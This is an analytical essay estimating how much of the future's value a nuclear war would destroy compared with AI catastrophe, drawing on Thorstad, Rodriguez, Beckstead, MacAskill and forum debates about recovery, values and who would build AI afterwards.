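None of this requires knowing the size of the future. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists estimates of the number of future lives, from 100 trillion if humanity stays on Earth for a million years to a trillion trillion trillion if it spreads through the Milky Way. A war that removed 9.8% of the smaller future would also remove 9.8% of the larger one, provided that e, r and d were the same in both. V appears in the expected losses from both nuclear war, P_n × L_n × V, and AI, P_a × L_a × V, so it cancels when we divide one by the other.

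When estimates differ between possible futures, the average must give more weight to the more valuable ones. Suppose humanity is equally likely to stay on Earth, with a future worth 1, or to settle other star systems, with a future worth 1,000. A war halves the chance of leaving Earth but does no other lasting harm. The Earth-bound future loses nothing and the spacefaring one loses half, so the simple average loss is 25%. But the loss share should be a fraction of expected value, and almost all of the expected value was in the spacefaring future, so the correct figure is about 50%.

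### If the danger never passes

The amount at stake does depend on the size of the future, and people who think existential risk is very high ought to expect a short one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this greatly reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe. His simplest model has a constant probability of extinction in each century, written here as q, and every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − q, the chance of surviving two is (1 − q)², and so on. Adding up all these chances gives

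expected value of the future = v × (1 − q) / q

If q is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. If q is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later risks unchanged. If q is 20%, the risk falls by 2 pp. Surviving this century is worth an expected 5v, which is this century's value plus that of the four expected after it, so the reduction is worth 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If q is 2%, the risk falls by only 0.2 pp, but surviving is worth 50v, so the reduction is still worth 0.1v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, however high the risk is. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is high. For example, a cut of 0.1 pp is worth 0.5v if q is 0.2%, but 0.005v if q is 20%.

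More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad lets value grow with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. If q is 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth only 4.5v. With the same q and no growth in value, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about 0.56v.

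A similar correction greatly raises an estimate of the cost of reducing biological risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce these risks by 1%. In one of their models, this would cost between $0.13 and $5 for each year of life saved. They had ignored all other threats to humanity. Thorstad included a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

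This might persuade a government to spend less on preventing both nuclear war and AI catastrophe, and more on malaria. It would not by itself change the ranking of the two dangers, because V cancels from the ratio. But harms that are negligible beside a vast future would be a noticeable share of a short one.

The deaths from the war are one such harm. A century with 8 billion people alive contains 800 billion life-years, so a war that kills 5 billion people and loses 200 billion life-years destroys the equivalent of a quarter of such a century. That is 0.025% of a future worth 1,000 centuries but 5% of a future worth five centuries, and it would have to be added to L_n.

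Delay could matter even more. Suppose the war causes a collapse that lasts two centuries, during which life has almost no value, and that extinction remains as likely as before. If q is 0.1%, the delay raises L_n from 9.8% to 10.0%. If q is 20%, the chance of surviving those two centuries is only 64%, and L_n rises to about 42%. Extinction through AI would then be only about 2.4 times as bad as the war. This is probably too pessimistic, since a society that had lost its industry would also have lost most of the technology that makes q so high.

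Falling birth rates could have a similar effect. Thorstad cites the demographers Geruso and Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born. When a population shrinks at a steady rate, the number of its descendants is proportional to its current size. A war that killed five people in eight would therefore remove roughly five-eighths of all future people, even if the survivors rebuilt everything else. Thorstad also cites Alexandrie and Eden, who suggest that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by at least a hundredth as much as extinction would. The war would do less lasting harm if survivors had more children than people do now, as people in poor farming societies usually do.

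### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future should be a moral priority, mostly reply that existential risk will not stay high. They say that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. If people survive the next few centuries, they say, the risk will become very low. The present does seem unusual, because our species is about 300,000 years old and would almost certainly not have survived that long if the risk had always been 20% per century. But the fact that the danger is recent does not show that it will pass.

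If risk falls after the time of perils, far more can be at stake. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming that risk is 20% per century during the time of perils and 0.01% afterwards. The value is 160 centuries if the perilous period lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty, because humanity would then almost certainly die out before the period ended. The later risk must also be extremely low. If it fell only to 1%, the same reduction would be worth 1.6 centuries, even if the time of perils lasted only two.

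Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to support such a large reduction. Uniting all nations, for example, would make decision-makers responsible for at most about twenty times as many people as a large country's government is now. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety, until risk falls towards zero. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction fear new technologies. Safety research can also create dangers, as when a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to direct one towards the Earth.

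These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the longtermist reply does not require that confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the time of perils lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries. If the chance that the danger will pass is only 1%, the same reduction is still worth 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to remain.

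The same uncertainty affects L_n. If the danger passes after two centuries, the future is worth about 6,400 centuries. If it never passes, the future is worth four. For someone who gives the first possibility a 10% chance, more than 99% of the future's expected value lies in worlds where the danger passes. In those worlds the direct deaths from a nuclear war are a tiny share of what is at stake, and L_n depends mainly on whether survivors recover and how good the recovered world is. A slow recovery would still reduce the future's expected value if it exposed people to two more centuries of high risk.

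Thorstad does not assess the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If that entity had good values, little would remain to threaten humanity's survival, and the future could be very long. An entity with bad values could also prevent extinction, but its control could stop anyone from correcting the mistake.

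## Whether civilisation would recover from a nuclear war

Most of the lasting harm from a nuclear war probably depends on whether anyone survives, and whether the survivors or their descendants rebuild industry before something else, such as an asteroid, ends the species. In the formula for L_n, e is the chance that nobody survives, and r is the chance of recovery, which depends on whether industry returns and how soon.

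Few people have tried to answer these questions. Luisa Rodriguez, who made one of the famine estimates above, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that when she began studying recovery she found plenty of hypotheses but almost no papers. She then wrote two studies, one about survival and one about the return of industry.

### Whether anyone would survive

In her 2020 study of survival, Rodriguez imagines three catastrophes and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

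| Share killed | Survivors | Infrastructure | Climate | Example | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Intact | Unchanged | Pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Badly damaged | Severe cooling | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Badly damaged | Severe cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

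She writes "fairly likely" in one sentence about the 99.99% case, but this is probably a slip, since her summary and final judgement both say the opposite. The 90% case assumes more deaths than most forecasts of a nuclear war. Even the pessimistic toll of 5 billion deaths is about 63% of humanity, so extinction after such a war should be less likely than in her 90% case, unless someone also uses biological weapons.

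Survivors would inherit grain stocks, shops, tools and fuel, so they would not have to produce all their own food at once. Rodriguez supposes that a nuclear war would destroy 55% of these supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance. She estimates that the rest would last 800 million people for a year or more. She expects a violent struggle over the stocks and further famine, which would leave between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people alive. By then they would have had time to learn to farm or fish, and between one and two billion people today are already subsistence farmers.

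The food may not last a year. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said that the world's grain would feed 4 billion people for only a week or two. At that rate, the grain left after a war would feed 800 million people for two to five weeks. Many more of them would starve, but extinction would not be much more likely, because each death would leave more food for the others.

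The effects would also vary by region. In the models Rodriguez cites of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming might remain possible in New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. An older study of a 10,000-megaton war estimated that lethal fallout would cover about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales this down in proportion to 7.5%. Billions of people would live outside that area, even if billions also lived within it. Abandoned nuclear reactors could also melt down, though Australia has only one.

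Her third reason for optimism is that survivors would live far apart. She thinks 100 to 1,000 people are enough to repopulate the Earth, so extinction requires every group of about that size to fail. Suppose 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 80 die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group's chance is 99%, the chance of extinction is 45%, but Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups of that size. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

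This calculation treats the fate of each group as independent of the others. Rodriguez acknowledges that some dangers, such as the cold, would affect every group, which would make her calculations understate the risk. If there were a 1% chance of something that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 1%, whether there were 80 groups or 80,000. The size of e depends almost entirely on how likely such a shared failure is. Rodriguez describes two ways it might happen. All the survivors might crowd into one habitable region, where a single disaster or attack could kill them, or small groups might avoid each other for fear of disease until each became too small to last. She thinks both are improbable, though she spent no more than ten hours on any part of the study, and about one hour on some parts.

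James Scouras, of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, is more definite. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), he sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody is left to repopulate the Earth. He reviews the ways people have thought nuclear weapons might kill everyone. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that this was virtually impossible. After the war, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, until scientists found that it was limited in extent and duration. In the 1970s, they feared that nuclear explosions would destroy the ozone layer. The fear of nuclear winter replaced this one in 1983, but Scouras thinks few scientists consider nuclear winter an extinction threat.

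This history is a good reason to distrust claims that a nuclear war would kill everyone. But when Scouras calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk and not an existential one, he uses "existential" to mean only human extinction. This report uses the word more broadly, to include a war whose survivors never rebuild civilisation. On recovery, Scouras writes only that a war could set civilisation back centuries, so his argument supports a very low e but leaves r open.

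### How long industry might take to return

In her second study, drafted in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez starts from a pessimistic case in which people have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering.

She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable. People in several parts of the world developed it independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so it was probably not a matter of luck. The industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. One case is not enough to tell who is right, especially since British methods spread so quickly that no other country had time to industrialise independently.

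Rodriguez therefore has to guess how long industry usually takes to follow farming. Her main estimate is 10,000 years on average. Her pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years, which assumes that industry would appear as early as it did in only one in ten reruns of history. She then estimates how much the remains of the old civilisation would speed this up.

| What would be different the second time | Effect on speed |
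|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures together gives about 3, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one.

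Rodriguez attributes the largest effect to institutions and values, but calls this estimate very speculative. It also fits poorly with her starting assumption that people have forgotten how to farm, since they would probably not remember property law or the scientific method either. Without the multiplier for institutions and values, her main estimate of the recovery time is 1,100 to 18,000 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 10,000 to 165,000 years.

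Rodriguez then asks whether humanity would go extinct from natural causes before it recovered. Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, so the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000. Using this last figure, she puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. The chance could be as low as 32%, but only under two extreme assumptions, a risk of 1 in 14,000 and her pessimistic recovery times. At 1 in 87,000, a recovery that took 3,700 years would have about a 96% chance of succeeding, and one that took 33,000 years about 70%.

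These percentages are not estimates of r, because they assume that industry is certain to return given enough time, and they leave out human dangers, such as weapons that survivors might find and use. Anyone who thinks there is a 5% chance that industry would never return, however long people had, should put r at no more than 95%, even if natural disasters posed no threat.

Her views have since changed, though not always in the same direction. In the 2021 interview she thought recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest, far less than the 33,000 in her draft. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. Others have since correctly reported that she considers it too optimistic, but her own statement was milder than that suggests. She wrote that the probability of permanent technological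 stagnation was "somewhat higher" than she had thought, and gave no new figure. She was correcting her conclusion about the return of industry, not the one about extinction.

### What could prevent recovery

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have already burned much of the world's most accessible coal. Rodriguez thinks enough remains for survivors to industrialise again. In 2018, a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as the whole of Britain in 1850. A smaller population would also need less coal, and people could burn charcoal. The mine's output is evidence that a great deal of coal lies near the surface, but the mine relies on huge machines and railways, and people with picks and carts could not dig or move the coal nearly as fast. The mine will also hold less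 coal the later the war comes.

Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how survivors could rebuild technology from scratch, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), for which Rodriguez did some of the research, William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at about 95% if survivors have coal and 90% if they do not. He regards this as one reason to leave coal in the ground. Both figures are quick estimates. If they are about right, running out of coal would double the chance of failure, but recovery would still be likely.

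Lost knowledge seems a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez estimates that about 700,000 libraries are in countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in very dry places unlikely to be part of a war, where books could last for centuries. Survivors could also learn by taking apart old engines and generators. One reader of the study thought 200 years would be enough for recovery, since invention was slow the first time mainly because nobody knew what was possible. A ruler who had read about aeroplanes would have a strong reason to pay for the research.

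But seeing an example is not always enough to recover a lost technology. European builders lost the Roman method of making concrete and had no equivalent until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Skills also decline in small populations, because most pupils are worse than their teacher and only a large group regularly includes some who are better. This may be why the people of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes.

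Rodriguez takes much of her account of rebuilding from Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, which describes the aftermath of a pandemic, with buildings and machines still in place. A nuclear war would destroy many of them. Rodriguez notes in her interview with Wiblin and Harris that Hiroshima and Nagasaki restored many services within days of the bombings, but the rest of Japan could send them help. No outside help would be available after a worldwide collapse.

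Rodriguez now worries most about climate as an obstacle to recovery. A nuclear winter would end within about ten years, but severe global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years. If the world became much less suitable for farming than it was for the first farmers, people might remain hunter-gatherers indefinitely. An industrial society could adapt with irrigation, new crops and air conditioning, but survivors of a collapse could not. The war's loss share should therefore include this risk, even though the war would not have caused the warming. Rodriguez says only that such warming is possible, and nobody in this debate has estimated how much it would lower r.

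A small population could grow back quickly. At 2.2% a year, the fastest rate in history, it would grow tenfold in about a century. At about 1% a year, that would take 240 years, and a population that had fallen to 10 million would need about 700 years to return to 8 billion. In the interview, Rodriguez describes the slower rate as typical of farming societies. That is too high as a long-run average, although Song China came close to it for about a century. In most farming societies, population growth used up the available land and left people too poor to invest in anything new. Survivors would have plenty of land at first, but they would face the same problem once they had filled it. Another reader of her second study objected that if fuel and metals were more expensive than they were in the 18th century, output might never grow fast enough to escape this trap, so scarce resources could prevent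 recovery rather than just delay it.

### If civilisation collapsed more than once

In the interview, Rodriguez worries more about repeated collapses than about a single one. People might rebuild without making the world any safer, fight another war with a different kind of bomb, and repeat this cycle until a natural disaster killed them. If each recovery has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

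The first war would not necessarily remove 40% of the future's value, because a civilisation that avoided it might still collapse later and face the same series of recoveries. Suppose every industrial civilisation has a 50% chance of becoming permanently safe and otherwise collapses, and that people recover from 95% of collapses. A recovered civilisation then has the same prospects as one that never collapsed, so the first collapse reduces the future's value by 5%, the chance that no recovery follows. Later collapses reduce it by the same proportion whether or not the war happens.

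The result is different if each recovery is harder than the one before. Suppose the chance of recovery is 95% after the first collapse, 90% after the second, 85% after the third, and so on. The chance of ten successful recoveries is then only about 3%. A war that causes the first collapse removes about 9% of future value, because the civilisation that recovers from it has a worse chance of recovering from the next collapse. If each civilisation has only a 10% chance of becoming permanently safe, the war removes about 16%.

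Nobody has measured how much harder each recovery would be than the last. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or a few times, but doubts there would be enough after many collapses. Coal takes millions of years to form, and uranium used up in a reactor is never replaced. Phosphate rock, which farmers need for fertiliser, ends up scattered through lakes and seas. A civilisation short of these resources might also take longer to develop ways to protect itself, while having weapons as dangerous as ours.

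Some things would be easier the second time, because people could melt down scrap steel instead of smelting ore and might find the books of two civilisations instead of one. These advantages would fade if recovery took thousands of years, because steel rusts and paper rots. Each recovery would probably be somewhat harder than the last, unless people rebuilt quickly enough to use what their predecessors left behind.

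### Plausible values for e and r

There is better evidence about e than about r. We know, at least in part, how few people a population needs to survive, how widely people are spread across the world, and how many can already grow food. These facts make extinction after a nuclear war very unlikely. Scouras sees no credible way it could happen, and the researcher Vasco Grilo's estimate is many orders of magnitude below 0.1%. A range from almost zero to 1% seems reasonable. The upper end allows for some shared failure that nobody has thought of, the likelihood of which is a matter of judgement.

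r also depends on how often a nuclear war would cause a worldwide collapse, since industry might continue in countries the war had spared. Rodriguez expects some regions to keep essential services even if half of humanity died, assuming their infrastructure is intact. If half of all large nuclear wars cause a collapse and people recover from 98% of collapses, r is 99%. If every such war causes a collapse, little coal is left, and long-lasting warming lowers MacAskill's 90% by another 10 percentage points, r is 80%. The 10-point reduction is an illustration, because Rodriguez gives no number for this risk.

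Extinction and failure to recover would together remove about 1% of future value at the favourable ends of both ranges and about 21% at the unfavourable ends. Nearly all of this difference comes from r, and most of the inputs to r are based only on judgement, including the chance that a war causes a worldwide collapse, the 10,000 years that industry takes to follow farming, the multipliers for speed, and MacAskill's percentages. The evidence about coal, libraries and natural extinction is firmer, but it mainly helps to show that recovery is possible.

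In *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, MichaelA (2020) proposed combining such estimates in a formal model, with separate figures for different kinds of collapse and recovery. A commenter objected that the assumptions would almost entirely determine the results. MichaelA agreed that the results would probably remain very uncertain, but thought that asking several experts for their estimates would show which assumptions cause the most disagreement. MichaelA never built the model. The chance that a nuclear war would cause a worldwide collapse is a good place to begin, because if only one large war in twenty would cause one, r is at least 95%.

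## Whether the recovered world would be worse

Even if the survivors of a nuclear war rebuild industry and everything that depends on it, the future could still be worse than it would have been without the war, because the new world might have worse governments or values. The fraction of value lost in this way is d in the formula for L_n.

The recovered world might have fewer or weaker democracies, and its people might trust each other less and cooperate less. A totalitarian state might find it easier to take over the world, and the people who build advanced AI might have worse values than those who would otherwise have built it. But people might restore democracy and trust within a century or two, so d can be large only if something makes the damage last. The most likely cause is AI that makes the values or rulers of its time permanent.

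A war counts as "recovered" in r if industry never stopped in the countries it spared, so d averages over two different situations. After some wars, people would rebuild over centuries. After others, a few countries would still have their factories and laboratories and be much more powerful than their ruined rivals.

### The argument that it would be worse

Nick Beckstead, who worked on global catastrophic risks at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He was answering people who thought humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, and so only extinction mattered much in the long run.

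Beckstead starts from the claim that the progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, including advances in science and wealth, the spread of democracy and religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and greater equality for women. Historians disagree about what caused it. David Christian told him that a species able to pass large amounts of knowledge between generations was almost bound to use fossil fuels eventually. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, other countries would never have developed computers or antibiotics. Beckstead guesses that historians agree even less about whether social progress was inevitable.

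There has also been no comparable disaster since this progress began. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but that was centuries earlier. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who knows almost nothing about trees. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches and survived, that person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

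Beckstead concludes that civilisation would probably recover from a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people, but that there is some chance it would not recover fully. Even a small chance matters, because such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, and the rest reduced the value of the future by an average of only 0.1% (d = 0.1%), the two expected losses would be about equal. Beckstead makes a possible exception for AI, where extinction may be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. His argument is a good reason not to ignore wars that people survive, but it does not establish whether d is 0.1% or 30%, and the comparison with AI depends on that.

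We also know too little about the causes of progress to rule out that a shock would help. Colin Rust, commenting on Beckstead's post, noted that historians usually think the Black Death improved life for the survivors in Western Europe. Labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom almost disappeared. Beckstead answered that the modern world may work too differently for us to learn much from the Black Death. That is a fair answer, but it leaves very little historical evidence for his own argument. Rust thought the First World War a more worrying example, because it killed many scientists, disrupted world trade for decades, and arguably helped to cause the Second.

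MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that the recovered world could be worse. A catastrophe that killed billions might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world today is more democratic than we should expect if history were rerun. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. He presents these as his own expectations and gives little evidence for them.

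The claim about luck matters because a lucky outcome is unlikely to recur. If only one run of history in ten would produce a world as democratic as ours, a war that wiped out every existing institution would leave a nine-in-ten chance of a less democratic one. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, suggests looking for moments when history obviously went better or worse than it might have. Many lucky moments would be a reason to fear that a recovered world would be worse. Rozendal found it very hard to identify any, but the thesis still concludes that we should expect catastrophes short of extinction to make the long-term future worse.

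In *odds of recovering values after collapse* (2022), Will Aldred asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers, and to say how many would end up with worse, similar or better values. One reader argued that recent history could easily have gone worse, for example if the Nazi or Soviet empire had become dominant. Another replied that different empires might have brought more equal economies sooner. The outcome of the Second World War is probably the best evidence that luck played a part, but a single narrow escape is a weak basis for an estimate.

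### The reply that the direction is uncertain

OscarD (2026) considers these claims one at a time in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* In the post's scenario, a country that is losing the race to build superhuman AI starts a war, and a severe nuclear winter then reduces the world's population to less than a billion.

OscarD doesn't expect such a war to destroy democracies in particular. The United States and Europe would suffer terribly, but so would Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa. The countries likely to do best are far from the explosions, have coasts that moderate the cold and provide fish, and grow more food than their people need. That describes Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD based this list partly on language models' answers, but it fits the climate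 studies Rodriguez used, which show much less cooling in the Southern Hemisphere.

This reply is convincing for a war followed by a severe winter, but less convincing for a milder war, because Beckstead was also worried about the power of open societies relative to authoritarian ones. Australia and New Zealand together have little more than 30 million people. If a large dictatorship survived with its industry intact, the survival of these two countries might make little difference to who governed the world.

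OscarD partly agrees with MacAskill that democracy owes its place in today's world to luck, and expects a world after collapse to be somewhat less democratic than ours. But if rebuilding took tens or hundreds of years, people in places such as New Zealand would remember democracy and might want it back. Democracies also tend to grow faster in the long run, according to research that OscarD cites, so the first society to industrialise again might well be a democracy.

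To estimate how often democracy appears, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. About four seemed to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala (in what is now Mexico). OscarD therefore expects at least one democracy to appear if a collapse leaves more than a few dozen separate societies. At a rate of 4 in 74, the chance of at least one among 36 societies is about 86%.

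OscarD calls this evidence weak. Even if the rate is right, one democracy among 36 societies would not make the world democratic, so the argument also depends on democracies outgrowing their rivals. Britain industrialised when only a small minority of its people could vote, which suggests that the first industrial power of a recovered world need not be democratic. However, *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, reports that societies with more popular participation tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. None of those disasters destroyed industry worldwide.

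OscarD notes that people in every age tend to admire the values of their own time, since their culture taught them what to admire. OscarD still thinks moral progress has been real, and expects a collapse to undo some of it but not all, because survivors would pass on beliefs such as the wrongness of slavery. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting food, but groups that cooperated would probably do better over the following years. Overall, OscarD expects the recovered world's values to be about as good as today's, with great uncertainty in both directions.

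Even if better and worse outcomes are about equally likely, d could be far from zero. One person who answered Aldred thought that 55% of the rebuilt worlds would have better values and 45% worse. If the better worlds gain 10% in value and the worse ones lose 10%, the war improves the future by 1% on average. If the worse ones instead lose half their value, because some fall under permanent dictatorship, d is 17%.

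The gains could be large too. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity avoids catastrophe, the future will on average be less than 10% as good as it could be, so a rebuilt world could do much better. But it is easier to see how a war could lead to permanent dictatorship than to a world several times better than the one we would otherwise have had. David Denkenberger, who studies how people could survive a nuclear winter, replied to OscarD that even if democracy and good values would return eventually, a totalitarian state might take permanent control first, or someone might build advanced AI while values were still bad.

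### Who would be left to build advanced AI

Carl Shulman thinks a nuclear war could do lasting political damage without causing a collapse. In an online exchange with Vasco Grilo, he described a war that largely destroys Russia, the economies of NATO and their supply of computer chips, leaving China to dominate the world while the race to build powerful AI continues. He argued that even without a severe nuclear winter, this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarianism, in which one dictator's values would override everyone else's. Shulman also feared that an all-out war would disrupt international cooperation and make a country with a secret stock of biological weapons far more likely to release them.

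MacAskill made a similar suggestion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought it quite plausible that a nuclear war's most important long-run effect would be on whether liberal democracies or dictatorships develop AI as capable as people.

Grilo had estimated the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and had concluded that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund AI safety. He saw a familiar pattern in appeals to postwar politics. People begin with dangers that scientists understand fairly well, such as famine. When research shows that these are very unlikely to cause extinction, they turn to dangers that are much harder to check, such as how a war would change the values of whoever builds AI.

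The history of fears about fallout and the ozone layer shows that the pattern is real, which is a good reason to be cautious about large values of d. But Shulman said that he had long argued against treating nuclear war as a direct extinction risk, so he was not retreating from a claim that research had refuted. Also, the probability of a danger is not zero just because the danger is hard to check.

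Grilo suggested that the United States might attack China as well, to avoid losing its dominance, which would leave no obvious heir. Grilo also said there was little research on how much it would matter if a dictatorship built powerful AI, or on how likely lock-in was, and Shulman agreed that academic journals had published little about AI in dictatorships. Grilo thought it quite possible that nuclear war had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to an AI lock-in this century. If the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 1%, fewer than one such war in a million would lead to a lock-in that would not otherwise have happened. This seems far too low, because a large war might destroy several of the few countries able to build powerful AI, and it is hard to be so sure that their absence would not affect the result.

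Grilo also replied that people who worry about AI and dictatorship should work on those problems directly. He thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways to prevent deaths from nuclear war were also the best ways to improve the politics of AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* similarly argues that promoting compromise over AI directly is more useful, even if preventing catastrophes is good overall. Shulman largely agreed about funding, saying he would give nuclear risk less than 1% of what he would give AI, though he thought an unusually cheap way to prevent nuclear war could do a great deal for future generations.

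This second reply may be right about how to spend money, but it has no bearing on d, which measures only the harm a war would do. It does point to a possible error, since a calculation could count a war's effect on AI risk twice, once in L_n and once as a larger AI risk.

### Whether a war would buy time

Some people think a nuclear war might improve humanity's long-run prospects. They argue that technology is advancing faster than people's ability to manage it, and that advanced AI will arrive before governments are ready. In their view, a war would destroy a lot of industry but fewer of the ideas behind democracy or human rights, so the rebuilt world might be wiser by the time it reached AI. Sören Mindermann made this case in a comment on Beckstead's post. He suggested that people who expect institutions to be unready might even see a catastrophe as the only route to a good outcome. He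 thought a catastrophe would add a few hundred years of social progress at best, and considered that fairly optimistic.

In the discussion of *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, one participant proposed a rule for people who care most about the distant future. Under this rule, collapse seems desirable if existential risk this century is greater than the chance that civilisation never recovers, and if the next civilisation would more likely than not be better organised to deal with its dangers.

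Being slightly better organised may not be enough for a recovered civilisation to make up for the risk of never recovering. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of coming through this century's dangers without a collapse, and a 10% chance of never recovering if it does collapse. To do as well overall, a civilisation that recovered and faced the same dangers would need an 89% chance of coming through them (0.80 ÷ 0.90), which means cutting the risk from 20% to 11%. It might also face more than one danger. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides the future into stages of technology that include a "time of perils", and a society that had fallen back to an earlier stage would have to pass through that time again.

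Beckstead doubts that extra time would help much. He thinks it is very hard to prepare for a technology such as advanced AI decades before it arrives, because nobody yet knows what work it will require. The character of the people and institutions in charge matters whenever the technology arrives, and a war could leave less careful scientists working for an authoritarian government in a violent world. He also sees no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress.

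Nuclear war might not delay AI. If industry survived in some countries, their governments could respond to the war by racing to build AI before anyone attacked them. Even after a collapse, books and abandoned machines might help survivors repeat past inventions faster than they repeated the social changes that came with those inventions.

A war might instead help by serving as a warning. MacAskill thinks this effect is real but limited. The world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid-19, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. Beckstead thinks people learn narrow lessons, so the 1918 flu is a warning about pandemics but not nuclear weapons. Mindermann replied that a disaster caused by a failure to cooperate might teach people to cooperate more generally. Beckstead was unconvinced, since many wars have come from such failures without making it noticeably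 easier to agree on climate change. The evidence from the 20th century is mixed, since the Second World War was followed by both the United Nations and a nuclear arms race.

These objections make it unlikely, but not impossible, that a war would improve the future on average. Even someone who thinks it would has no reason to want one, because governments could delay AI by agreement instead. MacAskill recommends slowing AI development once AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

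### The future without a war is not safe

The case for buying time depends on how dangerous the future would be without a war. Rozendal says we should compare each outcome of a disaster with what would happen without it. For a nuclear war, the alternative is a future in which people may still build AI that kills them or puts them under permanent dictatorship.

MacAskill calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding a near-total loss this century by the average quality of the futures in which people avoid it. Suppose that chance is 80% without a war, and that every recovered world faces the same dangers later. The table shows d for some invented effects of the war.

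| Chance of avoiding catastrophe after the war | Quality of the future if people avoid it | d |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Unchanged | 0% |
| 88% | 5% lower | −4.5% |
| 84% | 10% lower | 5.5% |
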